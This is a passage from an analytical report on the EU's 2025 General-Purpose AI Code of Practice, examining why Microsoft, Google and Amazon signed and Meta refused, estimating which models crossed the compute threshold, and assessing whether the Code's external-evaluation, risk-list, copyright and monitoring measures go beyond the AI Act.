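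Microsoft had been more forthcoming with the German government. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024) records that its German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a two-page paper on 10 February 2025 and a five-page paper on 8 April. The subsidiary sent the second after the 30 March deadline for participants' comments on the third draft. Governments were still worth persuading because their representatives on the AI Board would assess the final Code.

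In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft asked for "substantial revisions", which it thought could make the Code clear enough for companies to comply effectively. In April it welcomed several improvements and wrote that it still saw the potential for "an agile and practical method for model providers to demonstrate compliance". This is the closest Microsoft came to giving a positive reason for signing. It wanted a standard method, provided it was not too burdensome.

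The April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objects most strongly to compulsory external testing. Microsoft argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that few experts can assess systemic risks at the model level, and that there is no established way to tell whether an external test is valid. It concluded that requiring external tests would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external tests rather than require them, and only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and it could find qualified assessors.

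Microsoft also wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the list of compulsory risks. It argued that manipulation depends largely on the product around the model, such as a chatbot with a memory and a personality, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. The same distinction between a model and a system appears throughout both papers. For example, Microsoft objected to monitoring models after release partly because this could raise privacy problems and conflict with what "highly regulated global customers" require. This would be a bigger problem for a cloud company that hosts models for banks and hospitals than for a company that only runs its own chatbot.

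Setting Microsoft's main requests beside the final safety chapter gives a mixed result:

| What Microsoft asked for | What the final chapter requires |
|---|---|
| No fixed percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment | Enough staff, money and computing power, with no percentage |
| Security goals in place of detailed prescriptions | A security goal and a list of measures, which a company may replace with equivalents |
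| No reports every six months on whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it | A yearly assessment of the framework, but model report updates every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| No separate assessment of each model four weeks after notification | An approved framework by that date, and the model report by release |
| No reporting of near misses | Reports of serious incidents only, though a near miss can bring forward the framework assessment |
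| Optional external evaluation | Compulsory external evaluation before release, with two exceptions |
| More flexible ways to involve outsiders after release, such as rewards for finding flaws | Free access to the model for an adequate number of external evaluators, with an exception for similarly safe models |
| Harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | Harmful manipulation still on the list |

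Microsoft got much of what it wanted on paperwork and flexibility, but less on external evaluation. The final text lets a company skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to an existing one or if no qualified evaluator is available. These exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions. The final text has no exception for companies with good in-house experts, the condition that would have mattered most to a company of Microsoft's size.

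Microsoft signed a code that still contained the requirement it had argued against at greatest length, which weakens the idea that the industry simply wrote its own rules. The comparison does not prove that Microsoft caused any of the changes, because many companies and trade bodies asked for similar things.

### Amazon's silence

A week before the rules took effect, Kroet and Hess reported that Amazon and Google did not yet want to say whether they would sign. Google explained its decision a few days later. Amazon then appeared on the Commission's list of signatories, but as far as is known, it has not publicly explained why it signed.

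The German lobbying register contains one related document, *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act* (Lobbyregister, 2024), in which Amazon's German subsidiary supports applying the AI Act as uniformly as possible. It would like each country to have a single point of contact for companies, and ideally one authority that also enforces AI-specific requirements from other laws. The entry concerns national supervision and does not mention the Code. A preference for a single supervisor cannot explain why Amazon signed, because the AI Office is the single supervisor for general-purpose AI models whether or not a company signs.

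Amazon's signature shows that it accepted the Code's commitments, but not why. Its silence is not evidence of reluctance or enthusiasm, because the company may have had strong reasons that it kept private, or it may have regarded the Code as routine compliance.

### How much the safety chapter cost each company in 2025

Signing is less of a burden for a company with no model covered by the safety chapter, which in practice applies mostly to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. None of the three companies has published the training compute for each of its large models, so readers have to rely on partial figures and outside estimates.

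Google was almost certainly above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, has estimated that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, five times the threshold. By mid-2025, Google's flagship was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. A better model can take less computation to train, but it would be surprising if Google had cut its training computation to a fifth while competing to have the best model.

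Some of Google's models were below the threshold. The largest version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from March 2025, had 27 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 14 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. The safety chapter therefore mattered to Google mainly because of Gemini, its most important AI product.

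Microsoft, by contrast, was best known in AI in mid-2025 for offering OpenAI's models through its cloud and its Copilot assistants. OpenAI is the provider of those models, and it signed the Code itself. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if adapting it takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large OpenAI model would take far less than that.

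The best-known models that Microsoft developed itself were small. Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The training therefore took about 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 8.4 × 10^23, operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold.

But Microsoft was also preparing a larger model, MAI-1-preview, which it presented on 28 August 2025, four weeks after the first list of signatories came out. It had trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second at best, and developers often achieve around 40% of that in training. At this rate, 15,000 chips perform about 6 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in just over 19 days. Microsoft did not say how long the training took, so the total is unknown, but a run of a month or more on all the chips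 would have passed the threshold.

Of the three companies, Amazon is the one for which it is hardest to tell whether it had a model above the threshold. Its most capable model was Nova Premier, which it released in April 2025 without stating its size or the amount of training data. If Amazon trained it on 15 trillion tokens, it would pass the threshold with about 110 billion active parameters, a plausible number for a flagship. Amazon also tested Nova Premier for severe risks under its own safety framework, which suggests that it considered the model to be near the frontier. Neither point proves that the model passed the threshold. Like Microsoft, Amazon sells access to other companies' models, notably Claude, for which Anthropic is the provider.

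On these figures, Google accepted the greatest immediate burden, because the safety chapter covered its flagship model and the AI Office would now see some of its commercial secrets. Its signature is therefore better evidence of willingness to accept outside rules than Microsoft's, and probably than Amazon's.

Microsoft took on a burden by signing the code. It signed all three chapters, although it could have left out the safety chapter for the time being if it thought it had no systemic-risk model. It probably knew that it would soon have larger models of its own.

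All three companies had also done some of the work already. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and each had one by February 2025. They could adapt these frameworks, which made signing easier. But Meta had made the same promise and published a framework too, so this does not explain why the three signed and Meta did not.

Gry Hasselbalch, an AI ethics researcher whom Kroet and Hess interviewed, went further and called signing "just a formality". In her view, companies that refused would still have to read and follow the Code to understand what the Act required of them. This is fair for the basic transparency duties, on which the Act itself is fairly specific, but it understates the importance of the safety chapter, which is far more specific than the Act.

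### The objections of CCIA Europe

CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called for changes to the Code on the day the Commission published it. The association's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), its senior policy manager Boniface de Champris said that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and that, without meaningful improvements, signatories would "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories".

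He acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but still found them too prescriptive and gave external evaluations as an example. This was also Microsoft's main complaint in April. He was harsher about copyright, where he thought the text had become worse. His examples were complaint-handling mechanisms, specific requirements for search engines, and vague processes for developing new ways for rightsholders to opt out. The search engine requirements particularly affect Google and Microsoft, which both run search engines as well as developing AI models. Three weeks later, Walker also put copyright first among Google's reservations.

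De Champris also complained about timing. In June, CCIA Europe (2025) had called on the Commission to postpone the timetable because the Code, the guidelines and the template for the training summary were all still missing. The guidelines were still not ready on 10 July, but the Commission published them on 18 July and the template on 24 July. Google, Microsoft and Amazon therefore knew more when they signed than CCIA Europe did when it criticised the Code, though they had very little time to study the documents.

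Amazon and Google, two of the association's largest members, signed within about three weeks, and the text of the Code did not change in that time. If signing had put companies at a disadvantage, one would expect these members to have refused. Their decision to sign has several possible explanations.

The most likely explanation is that the comparison in the statement was incomplete. De Champris counted the commitments a signatory takes on beyond the Act, but not the work of proving compliance by another route. A company with large legal and safety teams might still find that route cheaper, but its outcome is less certain.

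The statement was also part of a negotiation. The trade body wanted "improvements", so it had good reason to stress the burdens of the current text. The Commission was already under pressure to simplify its digital rules, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* noted at the time that the Commission might revise them in an omnibus package. Members could sign the existing version while the association pressed for changes.

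The members may also have disagreed. An association that includes Amazon, Google and Meta needs a position they can all accept, and de Champris did not tell companies whether to sign. His statement is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon thought. There is better evidence of Google's view, because Walker repeated part of the criticism under his own name and Google still signed.

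## Why Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's decision in a short LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. TipRanks reproduced the post, which makes three claims:

- The Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers".
- It contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".
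- This "over-reach" will slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them.

These claims are independent of each other. A code could go well beyond the Act and still be clear, or be unclear without doing much harm to European business. Kaplan named no provision to support any of them, so readers have to infer what he meant from Meta's other statements.

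### What Meta had said before

Meta complained about legal uncertainty in Europe before the Code existed. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, after pressure from privacy regulators. That September it signed an open letter about data-protection law with Spotify and other companies, which called regulatory decisions "fragmented and unpredictable" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

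Meta held at the time that releasing its models in Europe was not worthwhile if it could not train them on European idioms, knowledge and culture. Fortune (2024) pointed out in a second article that X and Microsoft's LinkedIn were not training on Europeans' data either, but kept offering their AI in Europe.

Kaplan criticised the Code at a Meta event in Brussels in February 2025, a month after he became head of global affairs. He called it "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). Kroet reported him as saying that Meta would not sign the draft "as it stands today", which left open the possibility that it would sign a revised version.

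The July post repeats the complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act, but no longer calls the requirements unworkable or mentions open-source models. Perhaps the drafters had dealt with some of Meta's practical objections by then. But the post is very short, and Kaplan may have left those objections out.

Meta was also lobbying against the Act itself before it had seen the final Code. Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) shows that Meta's German subsidiary sent a two-page paper to two ministries and members of parliament in May and June 2025. The register lists the paper's aims as a pause in implementing the Act and better consistency with EU copyright and platform law.

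### Legal uncertainty

Meta gave its fullest explanation in October 2025, three months after the refusal, when it answered a Commission consultation on simplifying digital rules (Meta, 2025). It recommended removing the Act's entire chapter on general-purpose AI models. Meta criticised the Act in that response, so any link between its criticisms and particular measures in the Code is an inference.

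Meta objected that the Act requires evaluations with state-of-the-art methods even though researchers do not yet agree on how to measure systemic risk. It also objected that the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity without setting a technical baseline, and up-to-date documentation without specifying which changes call for an update.

Vagueness is an odd reason to refuse the Code, because the Code supplies much of the missing detail. For example, it describes the attackers a company must be able to resist and sets deadlines for incident reports and updates to model reports. Signing would therefore have helped Meta if vagueness were its only problem.

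Kaplan's claim is easier to defend as a complaint that signatories take on detailed commitments without receiving a presumption of conformity. The AI Office can still find a signatory's risk tiers inappropriate, the state of the art will change, and the Code is due for regular updates. If the Commission later investigates a signatory, it can also check the company's conduct against those commitments. A non-signatory can choose a method that suits its own models and change it without breaking a commitment. This argument is a reconstruction, and Meta has not made it in these terms.

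A weakness of this argument is that a company that refuses to sign also faces uncertainty, because it does not know whether its method of complying is good enough until the Commission has assessed it. Meta may have preferred this uncertainty because it has the lawyers and engineers to defend its own approach. But that would only show that the Code offered Meta too little certainty, not that it created new uncertainty, as Kaplan claimed.

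### Measures beyond the Act

Meta belongs to CCIA Europe, which criticized compulsory external evaluations and several copyright commitments. That criticism is the best clue to which measures Kaplan had in mind, and he likely meant at least some of the same ones. Determining whether those measures exceed the Act requires a close reading of both the Code and the Act.

Meta's own statements relate most closely to the Code on copyright. Under a recital of the Act, a provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law regardless of where it trained the model. Meta called this an attempt to extend EU law beyond EU territory, since copyright normally depends on where the copying takes place. The Code's copyright chapter turns this requirement into specific commitments, such as not circumventing paywalls and keeping web crawlers away from sites that courts or authorities have recognised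 as persistent infringers.

Meta had particular reason to be careful about copyright. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by authors whose books it had obtained from pirate libraries, largely because the plaintiffs had not shown that the training harmed the market for their work. French publishers and authors had sued Meta in Paris that March. Signing the code would not have decided either case, but it could have made it more awkward for Meta to argue that European copyright rules do not govern training in the United States. This is a possible motive, but Meta has not stated it.

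Meta also complained that the AI Office's template for the training summary requires commercially sensitive information and goes further than lawmakers intended. This complaint cannot explain the refusal, because the template is separate from the Code and Meta has to use it whether or not it signs.

These objections reflect a broader one, that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying models. Meta argued that a huge model that only translates text might cross the computation threshold but pose little risk, while a small model trained for influence operations could do real harm and stay far below it. Meta also cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that developers can achieve strong reasoning at a fraction of the usual training cost.

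This criticism of the threshold is fair, but the Act already allows exceptions for both kinds of model. The example also doesn't show that rules for users would be enough. Someone who downloads a model to run an influence operation is unlikely to follow them, and the developer may be the last one able to test the model before it spreads.

Meta estimated that complying with the Act's rules would take millions of euros per model release and tens of full-time technical staff, but it showed no calculation. It reported using about 31 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it had released by July 2025. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that training cost about 62 million dollars. Compliance costs of five million dollars would add roughly 8%, which is noticeable but unlikely to stop a company of Meta's size from releasing a model. Meta also argued that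 such costs are no lower for smaller companies, an objection that is more persuasive for small developers than for Meta.

### Harm to European companies

Kaplan's third claim is a prediction, and Meta's evidence for it comes from earlier disputes. In March, Meta (2026) told the Commission that regulatory uncertainty had delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months, and that European users then got only a text chatbot, without the image features available elsewhere. The chatbot in its Ray-Ban glasses arrived a year late. Chris Yiu, a public policy director at Meta, had made the same complaint about the glasses at an event in Stockholm in February 2025, according to GZERO Media.

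All these delays began before the duties for model providers took effect in August 2025, so the Code cannot have caused them. But they make the prediction more plausible in one respect, because they show that Meta holds products back when it considers European rules unpredictable.

Since September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama models that process images as well as text had excluded companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use finished products that contained the models. The exclusion also covered Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. When Kaplan warned of harm to European companies that wanted to build on frontier models, Meta's licence already barred them from building directly on its newest ones. Even if the exclusion shows that regulation drives suppliers away, the rules Meta blamed at the time were mainly about data protection, and changing the Code would not have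 changed those.

### What Meta stood to be bound by

Jackson (2025), in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, named Llama, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, as an example of what the safety chapter covers. This is true only of the largest Llama models. Meta publishes more about its training than Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which makes its position fairly easy to work out. The Llama 4 models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimates below count only the active ones:

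| Model | Status in July 2025 | Training computation | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Released July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25, published by Meta | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | Released April 2025 | About 4.1 × 10^24 (17 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens) | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Released April 2025 | About 2.2 × 10^24 (17 billion active parameters, 22 trillion tokens) | No |
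| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced but not released | About 5.2 × 10^25, if trained on 30 trillion tokens (288 billion active parameters) | Yes |

The estimate for Maverick may be too low, because Meta trained it partly on Behemoth's outputs and some of Behemoth's computation could arguably count towards the total. But Meta clearly had one released model with systemic risk and was preparing another. The safety chapter would have applied in full to Meta if it had signed, as it did to Google.

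Unlike Google, Meta had published the weights of its largest model, which makes the Code's Safety and Security chapter harder to comply with in some ways. If Google discovers a dangerous capability in Gemini after release, it can add a filter or withdraw the model. Meta cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so it would have to anticipate before release how they might retrain the model or remove its safeguards. This is probably Meta's best reason for finding the Code more burdensome than its competitors did.

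Other parts of the chapter are easier for an open-weight developer to follow. The security duties end when the company publishes the weights, and giving outside evaluators access is simple if anyone can download the model. Critics of open release would add that developers should test a model more before release if they can't undo a mistake afterward.

The Act's open-source exemption offered Meta little relief. It does not cover a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, and smaller Llama models probably do not qualify either, because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A licence with such a limit is not free and open-source under the Commission's guidelines.

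Meta had largely won the dispute over training data by then. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that a developer's "legitimate interest" can justify training on personal data. Meta began training on public posts by European adults in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. The board left national regulators to assess each case, so Meta somewhat overstates the decision when it says the board approved the legal mechanism Meta had originally proposed.

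### The letter from European companies

Kaplan cited a letter from early July 2025 to show that European businesses shared his view. In it, company leaders asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Kaplan said 44 companies had signed, while Quinn counted 49 business leaders in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*. More companies may have signed after the letter came out.

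Kaplan's list of signers is less reliable. In the version of his post that TipRanks reproduced, he named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. In the version LatestLY quoted three days later, he wrote only "over 40" businesses, which suggests that he edited the post. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* gives a partial list of signers that includes Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Siemens Energy (a separate company from Siemens), but not Bosch, Siemens or SAP. The heads of Siemens and SAP did criticise Europe's data rules that month in a joint newspaper interview, which Meta later quoted, but the interview doesn't show that they signed the letter.

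Many of the signers are large businesses that use AI models but don't develop them, the kind of company Kaplan was worried about. So their letter is reasonable evidence that they feared the Act would be costly or confusing. It is much weaker evidence against the Code, because they sent it a week before the final text came out. They also supported the Act's principles, according to RCR Wireless, and mainly wanted more time.

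Mistral AI, the French model developer, was among the companies that asked for the two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but it signed the Code a few weeks later. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, so neither support for a delay nor a commitment to open models had to lead a company to refuse, as Meta did.

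The Commission turned down the request. The companies later got part of what they wanted when the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

### Objections from Washington

The US government also criticized European AI regulation at the time. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code as drafted.

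Support from Washington does little to explain why only Meta, of the four, refused. It may have made refusal seem less risky to Meta, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon are also American and could have expected the same support. Kaplan did not mention such support in his post.

### What refusal did not mean

In his post, Kaplan did not threaten that Meta would ignore the Act or withdraw from Europe, nor did he explain how it planned to comply. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) concluded that Meta would "figure out its own way", but this is the news service's inference, not a promise from Meta. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, wrote that companies that did not sign the Code could expect more inspections.

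The immediate legal risk was small. Meta had released all of its existing Llama models before 2 August 2025, so it had until August 2027 to make them comply with the AI Act. The refusal would first matter for its next large model.

Meta's other lobbying also suggests that it expected to be regulated. In its German lobby register entry, Meta supports a lean national implementation of the Act and wants the Federal Network Agency to be the regulator. The choice of regulator would matter little to a company that planned to ignore the Act.

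### Meta's position since the refusal

Meta kept pressing for changes to the Code after refusing to sign it. On 5 September 2025, its German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a three-page paper. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026) lists the paper under a call to revise and harmonise the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the transparency templates, and the entry was still current in June 2026. Meta may have wanted a version it could sign. It may also have expected the Commission to judge Meta's methods against the Code even though it had not signed.

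In October 2025 it went further and recommended removing the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. In March 2026 it used milder language, asking the Commission to "reconsider" the chapter, but it still wanted the Act to regulate only high-risk uses and to leave the underlying technology to existing EU law. It also said the planned amendments were too limited and again called for a comprehensive pause.

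Meta signed the content-labelling code in 2026, but it is not known to have reversed its decision not to sign the July 2025 Code. It is also not known to have said publicly which of that Code's measures Kaplan meant.

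## Does the Code ask for more than the AI Act?

Meta justified its refusal to sign partly by claiming that the Code goes far beyond the Act, but the Code's official purpose is only to help companies meet duties they already have. A measure goes beyond the Act if a company could ignore it, do nothing equivalent, and still comply with the Act.

A voluntary code may include measures that go beyond the Act, because Article 56 calls for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. But a company that rejects such a measure is not trying to avoid the law.

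The Commission's August 2025 finding that the Code is adequate, recorded by Digital Policy Alert, does little to show whether the Code goes beyond the Act. The test under Article 56(6), as then worded, was whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A code can pass that test even if it also contains a good deal that the Act does not require.

Measures in the Code that go beyond the Act can also affect companies that have not signed it. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that a non-signatory could compare its own measures with those in the Code. Such a company may therefore have to explain why it has not taken a measure that the Act does not require.

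| Matter | The Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Evaluate the model, with adversarial testing (Article 55), "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" (recital 114) | Independent external evaluators must test the model before release, with two exceptions |
| Risk list | Assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" (Article 55) | Assess four compulsory risks and search for others |
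| Copyright | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and respect opt-outs (Article 53) | Follow specific rules on web crawling, infringing output and complaints |
| Monitoring after release | Assess risks from the "use" of the model (Article 55), for example by "post-market monitoring" (recital 114) | Monitor the model and give outside evaluators free access to it |

### Independent external evaluation

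In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft relied on recital 114 to argue that providers may choose between internal and external testing. Annex XI of the Act, which lists what providers must document, supports this reading because it refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* had already pointed out that the Act did not provide for the external audits proposed in the first draft. That draft also named the AI Office as a possible tester, but the final chapter does not.

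Defenders of the requirement can argue that the words "as appropriate" in the recital make the right kind of testing depend on the model and the risk, not on the company's preference. Article 55 also requires evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already used outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities in their risk assessments, so external testing was arguably part of the state of the art by 2025.

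The *Position Statement* from interface (2025) called stringent third-party assessments vital because they protect the integrity of a company's safety processes and give others assurance. This is a good policy reason to want them, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. But it does not show that lawmakers required external testing.

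Microsoft has the stronger argument. "As appropriate" would allow the AI Office to insist on external testing in particular cases, such as when a company's own evaluations were poor. The Code makes external testing the rule for every new model that is not similarly safe to an older one. A company with an excellent internal team could therefore satisfy Article 55 without external testing but still fall short of the Code if qualified evaluators were available.

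The drafters evidently knew the point was controversial. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the requirement stayed in the final version despite earlier discussions about removing it. In practice it adds fairly little, because the evaluators cannot block a release.

### The compulsory risks

No article of the Act lists chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber offence or harmful manipulation as risks that every provider must assess. A company could therefore argue that it may examine its own model and decide which risks to assess. Microsoft made a narrower version of this argument about manipulation, which it considered especially hard to measure before someone builds the model into a product.

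However, Article 56 expressly tasks codes with identifying the "type and nature" of systemic risks. Recital 110 also mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control as risks that deserve attention. It does not name manipulation, but it refers to disinformation and harm to democratic processes.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, answered the objection about models and products by saying that regulators set safety standards for car engines rather than certifying each vehicle model built with them. The comparison works well for knowledge of weapons, which a model brings to any product, but less well for manipulation, which depends more on how a product uses the model. Researchers can still test for manipulation at the model level by letting people discuss a political question with a model and comparing their opinions before and afterwards.

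The Code's list of risks mostly makes concrete the Act's general duty to assess systemic risks. A developer of a frontier model could hardly claim to have assessed foreseeable systemic risks if it had never checked whether the model helps with cyberattacks. The Code requires slightly more than the Act on manipulation, because a signatory must define measurable risk tiers even if it has good reasons to consider that risk negligible. The signatory may then conclude that the risk is low and release the model.

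### Copyright

The copyright chapter consists of a single commitment, divided into measures with quite different relationships to the law:

| What a signatory must do | Basis in EU law | More than the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it | Article 53 requires a policy | Hardly |
| Not circumvent paywalls and similar barriers when crawling the web | Copyright law requires lawful access and protects technical barriers | No |
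| Exclude websites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | Follows from the idea of lawful access, but no EU law prescribes such a list for AI training | Slightly |
| Follow robots.txt and other recognised opt-out signals | Article 53 requires companies to identify and respect opt-outs | No |
| Use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses | Copyright law prohibits infringement, but Article 53 does not mention output | Partly |
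| Name a contact person and handle rightsholders' complaints | No specific basis in Article 53 | Yes |

The output measure can be defended because a policy for complying with copyright law would be incomplete if it covered only the collection of training data. If a chatbot reproduces most of a protected song's lyrics, its provider may be liable whether or not it signed the Code. A Munich court reached that conclusion in November 2025 in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA against OpenAI.

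The complaints procedure adds to what the Act requires. A company could find and respect opt-outs without accepting complaints from individual authors, and Article 53 does not entitle authors to an answer. The German digital association Bitkom criticised the paperwork these complaints would cause. But the burden is small compared with training a frontier model, and a company may reject manifestly unfounded complaints.

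The Code encourages companies with search engines to ensure that publishers who opt out of AI training do not suffer in search results. The industry disliked this measure, which is relevant to Google and Microsoft, but they can decline to follow it without breaking a commitment. Google's reservation about departures from copyright law therefore has only a narrow basis. The trade body BSA (2025) even welcomed the final text's reference to the EU Copyright Directive and its exception for text and data mining.

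Rightsholders had the opposite complaint. At the end of July 2025, a broad coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers called the Code, along with its accompanying guidelines and template, a missed opportunity to protect their rights.

Opting out can be difficult for a freelance photographer, for example. She may not want companies to train on her pictures, but the pictures appear on her clients' websites, and whoever runs each site controls its robots.txt file. She could attach an opt-out to the image file instead, but the Code obliges a signatory to follow such a signal only if a standards body has adopted it or it is state-of-the-art and widely used.

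EU copyright law is less specific than the Code. It lets rightsholders opt out "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that an opt-out in ordinary language might be enough, because AI can read it. The appeal court was stricter in December 2025, at least for the technology available in 2021. If courts accept plain-language opt-outs, a company could follow the Code's crawling rules and still infringe copyright.

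The Code may well ask for less than the law on this point. The drafters also dropped the measure on datasets that companies obtain from others, which helps a company that buys scraped data instead of collecting its own. Photographers and authors can still sue in both situations, but they cannot expect the Code to prevent every infringement a court would recognise.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. The Act has no equivalent article for general-purpose AI models. A lawyer could argue that lawmakers knew how to impose such a duty and chose not to do so for these models. Microsoft made a related objection, that monitoring how customers use a model overlaps with the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

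The AI Act already requires some monitoring after release, so the Code does not go beyond it merely by asking for monitoring. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's use and to keep track of serious incidents. A company cannot do either if it stops monitoring the model once it is released. Recital 114 also names post-market monitoring as an example of how to assess risk continuously.

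The chapter leaves much of the monitoring method open. Samwald and colleagues list eleven examples, including user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must consider the list but need not adopt every item. A signatory that builds its model into its own products must monitor the model there.

The rules that give outside evaluators free access after release are harder to derive from the Act. This access includes the model's recorded reasoning, if available, and a signatory may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. These rules make sense for supporting independent research, but a company could monitor its model thoroughly without them. Meta is therefore right that this part of the measure goes beyond the Act.

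### Critics who wanted more

Civil society groups criticized the Code for asking too little, mainly on fundamental rights. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second separated these from "additional risks" for companies to consider, and the third put risks to fundamental rights, public health and democracy in an appendix "for potential consideration".

Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested in March 2025 that assessing such risks was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* argued that a draft prioritising existential risks contradicted the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

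A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), made the case in more detail. Its signatories, including the 5Rights Foundation and ARTICLE 19, argued that the draft let a company investigate only the optional risks it had selected, and that external evaluators would then have no reason to examine the others. They were particularly concerned about child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

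The drafters had defended their approach partly by arguing that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The letter's signatories replied that those frameworks were the problem. Meta's and Google's, for example, left out bias and discrimination.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading developers had published about their own practices. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove that the companies do what they describe, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the safety chapter is foreign to the industry. It is also consistent with the critics' suspicion that companies' existing priorities had shaped the Code.

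The final text partly met the critics' demands while dropping or softening other parts of the draft:

| Matter | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and similar risks | Optional | Signatories must consider them, then decide which are systemic |
| External scrutiny before release | Assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
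| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment not to retaliate | No retaliation, as one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Languages | Tests of multilingual models in the major European languages | No specific requirement |
| Infringing output | Reasonable efforts to stop a model memorising works and repeatedly reproducing them | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
| Repetitive complaints about copyright | Company may refuse them as excessive | Company may refuse an identical complaint that it has already answered |

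The number of safety commitments also fell from sixteen to ten, largely because the drafters merged overlapping ones, as Microsoft had requested. The final version is stricter than the third draft on fundamental rights and some copyright points, but it gives outside assessors a narrower role and whistleblowers less protection. The drafters considered existing whistleblower law inadequate, and in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated, anonymous reporting channel.

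Under the final text, signatories can no longer ignore risks to fundamental rights, but they can still set aside any that do not meet the definition of a systemic risk.

The disagreement stems from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination often falls outside this definition because a small, old model can also reject job applicants unfairly. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that such reasoning would exclude serious harms just because they do not depend on a model's sophistication.

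The drafters favoured the narrow reading and wanted the Commission to confirm it. They had assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computation threshold. The critics replied that the same definition mentions fundamental rights and that a model can have a significant impact through its reach.

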